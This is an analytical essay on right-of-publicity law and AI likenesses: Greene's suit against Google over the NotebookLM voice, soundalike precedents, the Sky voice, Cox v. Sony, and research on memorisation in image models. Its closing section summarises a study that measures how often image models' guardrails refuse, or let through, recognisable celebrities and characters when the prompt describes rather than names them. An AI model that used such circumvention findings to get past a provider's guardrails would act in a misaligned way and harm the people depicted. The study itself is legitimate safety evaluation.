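The scores don't show that Google trained on his recordings, because an actor who naturally sounded like Greene would presumably produce similar ones. Comparing Charlie with the actor would be more informative. The company could also have tested a few hundred other men with warm baritone voices to see how many reach 0.6. We can't judge how unusual the match is from a handful of NPR colleagues, some of them women. The scores also don't measure what listeners hear. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that people more often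 use such software to compare two human voices than to compare a human voice with a synthetic one.

The recordings Greene gave the court have a different weakness because their content overlaps. He filed two excerpts from *Left, Right & Center* with the podcasts NotebookLM made from them. Listeners will hear the same topics, and perhaps some of the same phrases, in both, which could make the two voices seem more alike. Podcasts made from documents unrelated to Greene would have been a fairer test.

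### Outputs and inputs

On 2 March 2026 Google moved the case to federal court. Google (2026) argued that all four claims were really about copying sound recordings and that federal copyright law therefore displaced them. This mattered because copyright does little to protect someone whose voice an AI merely imitates. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* describes a ruling that refused copyright protection to "voices qua voices", even when advanced technology does the mimicking.

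Judge Charles Breyer rejected Google's argument on 23 July and sent the case back to state court. He wrote in the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Greene's claims were "fundamentally about the program's outputs". They concerned the alleged taking of Greene's voice and identity, which copyright doesn't cover, and copying was only one way Google might have done it. Breyer contrasted this with an earlier case in which the whole claim was about a sample from a song. A recording can contain an entire performance but not an entire voice. Google had objected that the leading precedent on vocal imitation involved a human singer, and Breyer replied that its reasoning applied to imitation generally.

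In this order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided only where the case would be heard. It didn't decide whether Google is liable or whether Charlie sounds like Greene, and it didn't rule on Google's separate request to dismiss the claims. Greene had an advantage at this stage because federal courts resolve doubts about such a transfer by sending the case back.

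Breyer also did not adopt the resemblance test. He distinguished a claim about a voice from a claim about copied recordings, and a voice claim can still depend on intent. Greene alleges throughout that Google imitated him on purpose. If the resemblance was accidental, his judge-made claim is more likely to succeed than his statutory one, which requires a knowing use.

In the state court, Google filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss the claims at the outset. Coats (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, that a judge had overruled it. Greene can therefore continue his lawsuit, but he still has to prove his allegations.

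### Why the audience's view might be decisive

The general argument for the resemblance test has three premises. The right at stake is control over being recognised in what other people publish, recognition depends on what the audience sees and hears, and the audience never sees the prompt. Supporters conclude that neither the prompt nor its author's intent should make a difference.

Rothman's account of publicity rights and Greene's reaction to NotebookLM both support the first premise. Greene was troubled that a voice like his could lend credibility to conspiracy theories. This would presumably trouble him just as much if the likeness were a coincidence, since listeners would hear the same thing.

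The second premise is right only if "what it sees and hears" includes more than a face or a voice. The "Nanami" account had a voice like Kenjiro Tsuda's and the name of one of his characters. The same narration on an account called "Dave's Ghost Stories" might have made fewer viewers think of Tsuda. A test that compares only the voices would not capture the effect of the account's name.

The third premise is true of most audiences but not of the user. Someone who types an actor's name expects to see that actor, and may find a likeness in a face nobody else would recognise. If the user is the only viewer, the prompt can affect whether "the audience" recognises anyone.

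Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the prompt is irrelevant to whether the audience recognised someone. The prompt could still matter to whether anyone acted wrongly, so the conclusion goes too far. The argument therefore best supports remedies that don't require blame, such as the deletion Tsuda wanted or the replacement of a default voice. It gives much less support to the punitive damages Greene is also seeking.

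### People who look or sound like someone famous

Replacing a default voice can still hurt someone. If Google's account is true, a real actor recorded the voice and, like the friend in Tsuda's case, could lose the chance to license it because the better-known Greene sounds similar. The resemblance test tends to favour the more famous of two similar people because audiences recognise that person.

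It helps to distinguish lookalikes who appear as themselves from those who appear as the celebrity. *When Deepfakes Make Celebrities a Dime a Dozen* (Arnwine, 2025) describes Miles Fisher, who resented his resemblance to Tom Cruise for years before using deepfake technology to become "The Deep Tom Cruise" on TikTok. If Fisher played a lawyer in a television drama under his own name, he shouldn't need Cruise's permission, even if some viewers noticed the resemblance. On TikTok, however, he invites viewers to see him as Cruise, and the software increases his natural resemblance.

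A court can usually use the output to tell these cases apart, because it shows the account name, the haircut and the catchphrases. The resemblance test can therefore leave lookalikes free to work if it considers the whole presentation, not only the face. This is harder with NotebookLM, because listeners hear a voice but get no face or actor's name. Google could reduce the problem by crediting the actor, although many listeners would never read the credit.

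A wholly synthetic lookalike has no such right to work. If a generator invents a face that resembles a film star, nobody loses a livelihood when the designer generates a different one. So it seems reasonable to let a company rely on a lookalike's rights only if it can show that the lookalike is a real person, for instance by producing the contract and the original recordings. It should also show that the finished voice sounds like that person, since a model could have altered it to sound more like somebody else.

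A human soundalike can narrate only so many audiobooks, but Greene alleges that users have made millions of podcasts with Charlie. An AI version of an unknown actor's voice could therefore compete with Greene much more than the actor could in person. I wouldn't take away the actor's right to license their voice for that reason, but the scale makes Greene's worry about losing work more serious than if Google had hired the actor to present one show.

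### Parody and biography

A parody doesn't work unless people recognise its target, so a test based only on resemblance would forbid good parodies and allow bad ones. Arnwine mentions a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele used a deepfake of Barack Obama giving a speech to show how people could abuse the technology. The video would have been less effective if viewers hadn't recognised Obama.

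Biographies also have to identify people. If a film about a politician's life needed the politician's consent, we would mostly get flattering films. Rothman, explaining why copyright doesn't cover people, mentions the view that people are more like facts in the world than creative works. Other people need to be able to discuss facts, including unwelcome ones.

Supporters of the resemblance test can reply that it was meant only to decide whether an output identifies someone, and that the law can then excuse certain uses. Those exceptions needn't depend on intent, because a court can often see from the work itself whether it comments on the person, as Japan's Supreme Court did in the Pink Lady case. Greene's lawyers have anticipated this argument. They argue that California's exemption for news and public affairs doesn't apply, because Google used his voice to sell a product.

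An exemption may cover one part of an output and not another. Suppose a student uploads *Midnight in Siberia*, Greene's book about Russia, and NotebookLM turns it into a podcast presented by Charlie. The discussion of Greene and his book is ordinary commentary, and he shouldn't be able to stop it. But discussing the book doesn't require a voice like his, and the student never asked for one.

### Most faces resemble someone's

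The resemblance test would be unworkable if any likeness counted. Suppose a generated face could pass for one in every million people. In a country of 60 million, about 60 people could reasonably say it looks like them, and another generated face would just resemble a different 60.

Suppose 100,000 people see the face on a poster, and each knows 500 others by sight. That makes 50 million pairs of a viewer and an acquaintance. If one pair in a million produces a match, we should expect about 50 cases in which a viewer thinks the poster shows someone they know, such as a cousin or a former teacher. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, a face that enough people see will remind at least one of them of someone they know.

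When an output resembles a celebrity, strangers agree on who it is. If thousands of customers independently name the same actor, the poster identifies that actor to the public, but it doesn't identify anyone to the public if those 50 viewers name 40 different people. NotebookLM seems to lie in between, since several users named Greene but others named Laporte or *Armchair Expert*. A survey could help settle this by playing Charlie's voice to *Morning Edition* listeners, and to people who have never heard the programme, and asking who, if anyone, is speaking. Asking "Is this David Greene?" would suggest the answer.

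Agreement is less useful for private people. Each of the 60 has friends and relatives who might all say that the poster shows the person they know, but it can't be a portrait of all 60. If recognition by acquaintances were always enough, all 60 would have a claim. It seems better to require something that distinguishes the claimant from the other 59, such as a name, a tattoo or a workplace. A degrading fake that circulates in a pupil's own school would meet this requirement, because the setting makes it obvious who it shows.

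If the model had memorised a photograph from its training data, that photograph could also single out one of the 60, but nobody could discover this by looking at the poster.

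## How courts infer intent from circumstances

A court can order the café chain to hand over its emails and prompts, and lawyers can question the poster's designer under oath. The designer is unlikely to admit to wanting a particular actor's face, because people accused of taking someone's identity have a strong reason to describe their aims as innocent. So courts usually infer intent from what people did: whom they approached, what they asked for, what they rejected and which warnings they ignored.

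A fact is good evidence of intent if it would be surprising without that intent. Courts don't normally put numbers on this, but the reasoning works like betting odds. Suppose a juror initially thinks deliberate imitation and coincidence are equally likely. The juror then learns something that would happen in eight out of ten deliberate cases and two out of ten accidental ones, so the odds of deliberate imitation become 4 to 1. A second fact of the same strength makes them 16 to 1, but only if it is independent of the first, so two colleagues repeating the same rumour count as one piece of evidence.

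### Midler: a refusal, then a substitute

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the original singers of well-known seventies songs for a series of car commercials. It couldn't get them for ten of the songs, so it hired soundalikes. One of the singers it couldn't get was Bette Midler, who sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described the facts in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). The agency had sold Ford the idea by playing Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance". It then phoned her manager, who said no as soon as he heard it was for a commercial. The agency next hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, played her the record and told her to "sound as much as possible like" it.

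Midler's refusal alone would be fairly weak evidence. It shows that the agency had wanted her and knew she didn't consent, but an agency that can't get its first choice has to hire someone else. The instruction to Hedwig is much stronger evidence because it shows what the agency still wanted after the refusal. The court considered the two together, asking why the defendants had approached Midler, and then found a soundalike and told her to imitate Midler, if Midler's voice "was not of value to them".

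The appeals court sent the case to trial, where company officials conceded that they had given the instruction. The jury awarded Midler $400,000, and the Supreme Court let the award stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

The ruling is narrower than California's general judge-made claim, whose four elements don't include intent. It covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, so an accidental soundalike falls outside it. If Google's hired actor simply sounds like David Greene, Greene's judge-made claim may therefore be harder to win than the four elements suggest. The Ninth Circuit also decided that California's statute didn't help Midler because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own, and Google could make the same argument about its actor.

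### Waits: warnings and rejected versions

Tom Waits, a singer with a famously gravelly voice, refused to do commercials and said so in interviews. In 1988 the snack company Frito-Lay and its agency, Tracy-Locke, broadcast a radio advertisement for corn chips modelled on his song "Step Right Up", a parody of sales patter. The Ninth Circuit's *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992) describes how they chose the singer for the advertisement.

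They first tried a respected professional with a deep, bluesy voice, but executives at both companies disliked the result. They then auditioned Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits in his own band. The commercial's musical director told Carter not to expect the job because such a close imitation might cause legal trouble, but Carter got it. At the recording session, the agency's executive producer, David Brenner, asked him to tone the imitation down, but neither the client nor the creative team liked the result. As a precaution, Brenner then recorded another version with a different singer.

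The defendants said they had deliberately copied Waits's style, but not his voice. Their rejection of other singers and versions is good evidence against this. If they had wanted only a bluesy style, the first singer could have supplied it. Their rejection of the toned-down recording is more ambiguous, since a mimic may simply sing worse when he holds back the imitation.

The warnings show that people at the agency knew about the resemblance, but not that they wanted it. Brenner told Robert Grossman, the executive in charge of the Frito-Lay account, that the commercial was too close to Waits's voice. Grossman still recommended Carter's version, told Frito-Lay about the legal risk and promised that the agency would cover any damages. Companies often make such promises, so this one would mean little by itself, but it means more when a safer recording is ready to broadcast and the client chooses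 the risky one.

Grossman had also spoken with a lawyer by phone for ten minutes on the day of release. The lawyer saw a risk of a lawsuit but thought it would lack merit, because the law doesn't protect a style of music. But Grossman had told him only that the commercial had the same "feeling" as Waits's music, not that the singer sounded like Waits, so the advice did little to help the agency in court.

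The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the use of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice can include consciously disregarding someone's rights. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award, finding that the defendants "knowingly took a calculated risk". Because the court was reviewing a jury's verdict, it asked only whether a rational jury could have reached that verdict when the evidence was read in Waits's favour.

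Midler received no punitive damages for a very similar imitation, perhaps partly because no court had clearly established her right when Ford's agency copied her. By the time of the corn chip advertisement, the ruling in her case was three months old and Tracy-Locke's staff knew about it.

Writing down a worry can protect a company as well as hurt it, so keeping no record isn't necessarily safer. Brenner's alternative recording was meant to protect the agency, but it ended up proving that Frito-Lay had a choice. If Frito-Lay had broadcast the alternative, the same records would have been an excellent defence.

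Even with strong evidence of intent, Waits had to prove resemblance. The trial judge told the jury that the imitation had to make people familiar with Waits's voice believe he was singing, not just remind them of him. A less skilled impersonator given the same instructions could have left Waits without a claim for misappropriation of his voice.

### Onassis: choosing a face for its likeness

Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, the former First Lady, never appeared in advertisements. In 1983 a magazine advertisement for the fashion house Christian Dior showed a fictional wedding with several real celebrities among the guests. Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked remarkably like Onassis, stood behind two of them. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Justice Edward Greenfield of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, wrote that the resemblance was "no mere happenstance". The advertisement's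 makers had asked an agency called Ron Smith Celebrity Look-Alikes for someone who could pass for Onassis.

Dior's team hadn't approached Onassis, and Greenfield held that they knew she would almost certainly refuse. Their decision not to ask counted against them, even though Ford's agency had been faulted for asking first. The request to the lookalike agency was much stronger evidence of intent, because it's hard to think of an innocent reason for making it. Whether the advertiser had asked first mattered little in either case, so the rulings don't mean that an advertiser loses either way.

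Onassis didn't strictly need to prove intent. New York's statute forbids using a living person's "portrait or picture" in advertising without written consent, and knowledge matters only for extra damages. But the photograph showed Reynolds rather than Onassis. Greenfield relied on an older case about a film in which an actor played a real person, a ship's wireless operator. The court had treated the film as containing a picture of the operator because its makers intended to represent him and succeeded, so intent helped decide whose picture it was.

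Greenfield granted a limited injunction. It barred Reynolds from posing as Onassis in commercial advertisements but still let her use the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays.

The same photograph included a lookalike of the late French president Charles de Gaulle. Only part of his nose and chin was in the frame, and Greenfield noted that he wasn't readily recognisable. Dior's team had apparently tried to portray two famous people but produced a recognisable likeness of only one.

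### OpenAI's "Sky" voice

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first five voices in September 2023, including one called Sky. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a more conversational version of ChatGPT with that voice, which reminded many listeners of the actress Scarlett Johansson. Johansson said publicly that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her the previous September to voice the system, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. Altman had also posted a single word, "her", the title of a 2013 film in which Johansson voices an AI companion.

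OpenAI paused Sky but denied the accusation. The company said the voice belonged to a different professional actress "using her own natural speaking voice", in a statement quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says chatbot voice is not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson* (2024).

OpenAI's approaches to Johansson resemble Young & Rubicam's call to Midler's manager. They show that OpenAI saw value in her voice and, after the first approach, knew she had said no. But the order of events seems to have been different, because OpenAI reportedly hired the Sky actress before it approached Johansson. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) lists documents, recordings, casting directors and the actress's agent as the evidence behind the reporting on the actress. If OpenAI did hire her first, it did not hire her as a substitute after Johansson refused.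 It could still have had Johansson in mind when it cast the part, so what it told the casting directors and the actress matters more than the dates.

OpenAI's point about the actress's natural voice is also incomplete. Barbara Reynolds was using her own face, and a company can take advantage of a likeness by choosing someone who already has it, without asking for an imitation.

Altman's "her" post is evidence about OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to demonstrate Sky rather than one of its four other voices. It suggests that he wanted people to connect the product with the film, whether through Johansson's voice or only through the idea of a computer you can talk to as if it were a person. Either way, it is weak evidence about the casting a year earlier. The post may also have affected what people heard, since somebody who has just read "her" is more likely to notice a resemblance to Johansson.

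The American radio network NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR (2024) reported that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than those of 98 per cent of the others, but several of the researchers' AI models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar. The researchers thought Sky and Johansson were probably not the same speaker.

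The study is decent evidence that Sky sounds like Johansson, but it does little to show that OpenAI intended the likeness. About a dozen of the 600 actresses, or 2 per cent, were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was. If OpenAI had picked a voice at random, she would have ranked that high only about one time in 50, but no company picks a voice that way. Suppose OpenAI wanted a warm, slightly husky voice, and 60 of the 600 actresses, including Johansson, have one. She would then be among the closest dozen about one time in five, even if OpenAI wasn't trying to imitate her. NPR also asked for the comparison because people had already noticed the likeness, so a high score was to be expected whether or not OpenAI had planned it.

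The public evidence that OpenAI wanted to evoke the film is considerably stronger than the evidence that it hired a Johansson soundalike.

### Inferring copying from access and similarity

In copyright cases, courts can infer copying from circumstantial evidence. A songwriter who claims that a rival copied a tune seldom has a witness, so courts let the songwriter show that the rival had access to the tune, meaning a reasonable opportunity to hear it, and that the two tunes are similar in ways that suggest copying. The rival can answer with evidence of independent creation, such as dated drafts. Independent creation is a complete defence, because someone who writes the same tune separately has not copied it. The songwriter must also show that the rival took enough protected material to infringe.

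This method can't simply be applied to voices and faces. The Ninth Circuit noted in Midler's case that imitating a recorded performance, however exactly, doesn't infringe the copyright in the recording. The method also proves copying but not intent, since someone can copy a half-remembered tune without realising it. But it helps separate coincidence from unnoticed copying, which matters for generated faces.

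Access is useful evidence of copying only if some people have it and others don't. A model trained on much of the web has had access to photographs of nearly every celebrity, so access gives a court almost no help in deciding whether a face that resembles a film star's was copied. It is far more useful when the face resembles a private person's. If a generated face closely matches a Kyrgyz shepherd whose only online photograph is in the training data, copying becomes a serious possibility, but if no photograph of him is there, the likeness is almost certainly chance.

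For an AI voice, the hired actor's contract and recordings could prove independent creation, but not why the company chose that actor.

### Avoiding knowledge on purpose

Under the American doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A careless person meets neither condition, while a reckless person may be aware of the risk but have done nothing to stay ignorant.

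Grossman's phone call to the lawyer isn't really wilful blindness, though it is somewhat similar. Brenner had already told him that the commercial was too close to Waits's voice, so Grossman knew about the likeness and avoided only a legal opinion about it.

A better example would be a deployer that receives emails saying one of its ready-made voices sounds like a particular actor. An engineer proposes comparing the two, and a manager forbids it because they might match. The manager suspects a specific fact and has blocked the obvious way to check it. A rule requiring actual knowledge gives deployers an incentive not to look for likenesses, and the doctrine would remove some of that incentive in cases like this.

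It wouldn't remove all of it. A deployer that never builds a face-matching system knows that some of its millions of pictures must resemble real people, but it doesn't strongly suspect that any particular one does. A claimant would struggle to prove either condition.

### Companies whose users make the likeness

Ford's agency and Tracy-Locke made the imitations themselves, but a deployer often supplies a tool that somebody else uses. American copyright law now requires much more to establish a supplier's intent than it once did. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

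Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music businesses sent it 163,148 notices about accounts used to share music illegally. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement it was told about. A jury had ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

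The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable. A service provider is responsible for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringing, and a claimant can prove that intent in only two ways:

- the provider induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts;
- the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

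The judgment illustrates inducement with *Grokster*, a 2005 case in which file-sharing companies had promoted their software as a way to get copyrighted works. Sony's Betamax video recorder, the subject of a 1984 ruling, was not tailored to infringement, because people could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough to show either inducement or tailoring.

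Under this rule a claimant can't prove intent just by showing that a provider received notices and failed to act, however many notices there were. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, wrote that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard based on knowledge plus a material contribution. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the narrow rule. Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes her warning that a provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a website hosting only illegal copies and face no liability. She would have kept other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

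Knobbe Martens' note *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability in Cox Communications v. Sony Music* mentions potential implications for generative AI. These may be modest for likenesses, because *Cox* interprets copyright law and state courts deciding right of publicity claims don't have to follow it. An image generator also creates the likeness, while an internet provider only carries what its subscribers send. A claimant can therefore argue that the deployer itself used the likeness, without having to hold it responsible for somebody else's act.

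The reasoning fits better when a developer releases a model that people download and run on their own computers. Advertising the model with the slogan "Sound like any film star" looks like inducement. If the developer sells the same model for narrating audiobooks, a court following *Cox* would probably find neither inducement nor tailoring. Even releasing a model that produces only one actor's voice might not count as tailoring, since the actor could license it and comedians could use it for parody.

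### Results that are nearly certain

In American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a person intends a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from their act, even if they don't want it. Someone who throws a lit firework into a crowded lift can't disprove intent by saying they only wanted to see the sparks. Knowing that there is a serious risk, or even a likely one, is not enough to meet this standard.

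In the earlier example, the developer's tests show that one generated face in 10,000 closely resembles someone in the training data. If customers generate a million faces, the expected number of such likenesses is 100, so the developer is practically certain to reproduce somebody. But if those likenesses are spread evenly over a million people, each person's chance of being reproduced is about one in 10,000, so none of them could say that the developer was substantially certain to reproduce their face in particular.

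If courts let claimants add up small risks in this way, nearly every large business would count as intending some injury. The doctrine makes more sense when the victim is foreseeable. Suppose the developer's tests show that one common product phrase nearly always returns the face of the same person, who models for a shopping site. If the developer leaves the phrase working after learning this, its position is much closer to that of the person with the firework.

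### What the evidence looks like in an AI product

Waits won partly on witness testimony. According to the Tom Waits Library's *Copyright*, he didn't sue Stephen Carter, who had earned only the standard rate for the job, and Carter became one of his strongest witnesses. An image generator can't testify about what the designer seemed to want, but a deployer may have a written copy of the instruction, which in a recording studio might have survived only in memory.

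The deployer's copy of the prompts can be misleading. A designer who wants a particular actor may describe the actor's features without typing the name, generate 40 faces and keep the one that looks like the actor. Each prompt is innocent on its own, and the intent shows only in which face the designer keeps, much as Frito-Lay's intent showed when it kept rejecting singers who didn't sound like Tom Waits. If the designer chooses the face on their own computer, the deployer never sees that choice.

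Training records may bear on whether a developer knowingly used someone's identity. Quinn Emanuel describes a lawsuit by artists against Stability AI and other image companies. The defendants argued that collecting pictures indiscriminately from the web is not a "knowing use" of anyone's identity, and that users type in the names. This argument is reasonable for an uncaptioned photograph among billions, but much weaker if the developer filed an actor's recordings under the actor's name and then sold a voice made from them. Weintraub Tobin's *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026) likewise treats training data and "knowing use" as key to Greene's case against Google.

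A court sees all this evidence months or years later, and it can compel companies to disclose records and can question the people who made them. A classifier has to produce a result within moments, usually from the request and the output alone. Those don't show why a user rejected the first 39 faces, or whether the fortieth will go on a poster or in a private birthday card. The table pairs the evidence in these cases with its closest equivalent in an AI product. System instructions are the standing directions a deployer gives a model before any user writes to it, and training labels are the captions or file names attached to training material.

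| Evidence in court | Counterpart in an AI product | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young & Rubicam's instruction to Hedwig | The prompt and any uploaded picture or recording | The user and the deployer | Before generation |
| The singers and versions that Frito-Lay rejected | The edit history, including discarded results | The user, and the deployer if the work stays in its product | Only after several attempts |
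| Dior's request to the lookalike agency | System instructions, such as "use a voice like this actor's" | The deployer, and a court through disclosure | Before generation |
| The Midler record that the agency played to Hedwig | Training labels that connect a face or voice to a name | The developer, and a court through disclosure | Before release |
| The file-sharing companies' promotion in *Grokster*, or Altman's post | Marketing, including product names and sample prompts | Everyone | From publication, sometimes after the output exists |
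| Brenner's warnings to Grossman | Complaints from users or the person depicted | The deployer and whoever complained | After the first outputs, but before later ones |

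## Likenesses that nobody asked for

Courts look for signs of a plan, but an image generator can produce a real person's face without anyone planning it. Researchers have measured how often real models produce results like those in the invented cases B and C. Case C, in which a user names someone and gets the wrong face, is common. Case B, in which a user gets a real person's face without asking for it, seems much rarer. It is also harder to measure, because the model may have memorised a photograph or made up a face that happens to look like somebody.

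### How a phrase brings back a photograph

A model has memorised a training image if it can reproduce the image, or a distinctive part of it, almost unchanged. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) attributes memorisation to a combination of causes: models are large enough to store distinctive images, training ties images closely to words, and models rely too heavily on particular caption-image pairs.

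Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain the process mathematically. At each step, a typical image model makes two guesses about the finished picture, one using the prompt and one ignoring it. It then exaggerates the difference between them by a factor called the guidance scale, *g*:

guided guess = *g* × (guess with the prompt) − (*g* − 1) × (guess without it)

Suppose one of the numbers describing a picture averages 10 across the training images but is 12 in one photograph. The first step starts from pure noise, so the guess without the prompt is close to the average, 10. Most prompts fit many pictures, so the guess with the prompt is usually a blurry average too. But if the model has learnt to connect the prompt with that one photograph, its guess with the prompt can be 12 at the first step. With a guidance scale of 7, the guided guess is then 7 × 12 − 6 × 10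 = 24, which overshoots the photograph's value and pushes the picture strongly towards the photograph.

The next step starts from the altered picture, so even the guess made without the prompt can move towards the photograph. If both guesses have reached 12 by the last step, the result is 7 × 12 − 6 × 12 = 12, an exact copy. The starting noise, which normally gives each picture a different face, has hardly affected the result. The proof assumes that the model makes the best possible guesses, which real models only approximate.

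Earlier research found that particular "trigger" words bring back training images, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on those findings. Short prompts may also be riskier. Stable Diffusion pads each prompt to a fixed length, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that the padding contains near copies of a single summary of the prompt, increasing that summary's influence. Every memorised prompt in earlier research was under 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving room for more than 30 of these copies. Version 2.1 of Stable Diffusion removed the duplicates and reproduced far fewer images exactly.

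A generic phrase that should fit thousands of photographs can make a model reproduce one of them, seemingly because of how online shops make their pictures. A print-on-demand shop might photograph one man in a plain apron and use software to add thousands of designs to it. The captions differ, but they all mention an apron, and the same man appears in every picture. A model trained on those pictures can learn to associate the word "apron" with his face. Software that removes duplicate images from training data may keep them all, because the designs make each picture look different as a whole. Researchers call the part that stays the same a template.

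### Testing shopping phrases

Yarkoni and colleagues tested this explanation without access to any training data. They took their 108 product phrases from March 2021 versions of shopping sites, shortly before the last web crawl that fed LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images. They combined each phrase with simple colours and patterns and generated about 11,400 pictures. Software then masked the product and searched for recurring backgrounds. Forty-three of the phrases reproduced a total of 67 templates. An earlier team that searched for exact copies of whole images found 109 among 175 million generated pictures.

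Many of the templates showed only household goods, but a few showed people whose original photographs the researchers found online. A magazine had already named one of these people. Some outputs combined several sources, such as one person's hair with another's tattoo. Such a picture is copied, but it may identify neither person unless somebody recognizes the tattoo.

The researchers chose phrases that they expected to work, so we can't conclude that 40 per cent of ordinary requests bring back a template. Records of what people type are more informative. One of the phrases appeared in 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, or about one in 2,200, and in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts, or about one in 560. The researchers ran 35 short prompts from these records, and 15 of them reproduced memorised content.

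If that share held for all prompts containing these phrases, between one prompt in 1,400 and one in 4,700 could reproduce a template. The rate for faces is probably much lower, since many templates contain no people and the researchers picked the shortest prompts. But these 108 phrases are surely not the only ones that can reproduce templates.

Seventy volunteers compared original photographs with generated pictures and said which pictures contained copied elements. Their answers supported the researchers' judgements. The study shows that people can see the copying when they have the original in front of them, but it doesn't show that a poster's audience would recognise the person without it.

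More recent models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, copied less, sometimes reproducing only a pose or a rough resemblance. But the researchers mostly tried phrases that had worked on the old model, so a new search might find others that work on the newer ones.

### When a name brings back the wrong face

Case C is easier to study because the user specifies whose face they want. In the NAMESAKES study, Alper and colleagues measured memorisation as the average embedding similarity between each person's Wikipedia photograph and the four generated faces. They measured fame by Wikipedia page views on a logarithmic scale.

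The modest correlations mean that fame accounts for only about 13 to 28 per cent of the variation in likeness. A developer that blocks only the most famous names will therefore block some people the model can't draw and miss some it can. Likeness also varies by model. In one example, two Stable Diffusion XL models produced fair likenesses of the actress Casey Wilson, while two Flux models drew unrelated women.

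Some of the variation comes from the measurement. When crowd workers rated 100 of the likenesses, their ratings correlated at 0.56 with the software's scores. The correlation was 0.74 for White people but only 0.36 for Asian people, so the study's results are more reliable for some groups than for others.

The researchers also found a way to estimate memorisation without a photograph. A model that has memorised a face should draw it consistently, and differently from the faces it draws for other names. Together, these measures explained 58 per cent of the variation in likeness for the base version of Stable Diffusion XL, and 33 to 44 per cent for the other three models. People could use the measures to check whether a model has memorised their face without giving the model's owner a picture. The check is less reliable for models that draw similar faces whatever the name.

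Models invent faces to suit unfamiliar names, so someone who types a neighbour's name may get a picture of someone else of the same gender, race and age.

When two people share a name, the intent and resemblance tests can each be right about a different person. Alper and colleagues mention that Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. A student who asks for a picture of the researcher may well get the basketball player. Under the intent test, the student would have targeted the researcher, but under the resemblance test, the picture would identify the player.

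### Naming a celebrity and describing one

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) compares requests that name a subject with requests that only describe it. Most of the researchers work for Sony AI, part of the Sony electronics and entertainment group. In March 2026 they tested 14 image models, including 11 companies' own services and three models that anyone can download. The 201 subjects included celebrities, superheroes, cartoon characters, video game characters and company logos.

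There were nine requests for each subject. One gave the name with a short label such as "actor", and two gave the name with a description. The other six left out the name: two were lists of keywords, two were descriptions of about 30 words, and two were descriptions of about 60 words. The language model Llama 3.1-8B wrote the descriptions and keywords. Of the 1,809 requests in total, 414 concerned 46 celebrities.

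Each image model generated two pictures for every request it accepted. Another AI model, Qwen3-VL, then judged whether each picture contained a recognisable person, character or logo. The researchers reported how often the models refused a request and how often a request led to something recognisable, counting refusals as failures.

Across all subjects, the models refused 12 per cent of requests on average and produced something recognisable for 34 per cent. The downloadable models refused none, while Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half. The rate of recognisable results ranged from 14 per cent for Amazon's Nova Canvas to 49 per cent for Google's Imagen 4. The average was about 50 per cent when the request included the name and 27 to 28 per cent when it didn't.

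Celebrities were different. The table gives the average results for the 60-word descriptions, which never included the name.

| Subject | Recognisable result | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 48% | 15% |
| Company logos | 31% | 2% |
| Video game characters | 28% | 8% |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 27% | 9% |
| Celebrities | 8% | 6% |

The shorter descriptions of celebrities gave the same averages, and the keyword lists gave 7 and 4 per cent. Depending on the form of the request, PixArt-Sigma, one of the downloadable models, produced a recognisable result 1 to 3 per cent of the time, while Imagen 4 did so 11 to 20 per cent of the time.

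The most likely reason for the low rates is that a face is harder to describe than a costume. A gold tiara and a lasso suggest Wonder Woman, but the description of the actor Daniel Craig mentioned short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which fit many men. Hoag and colleagues add that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output.

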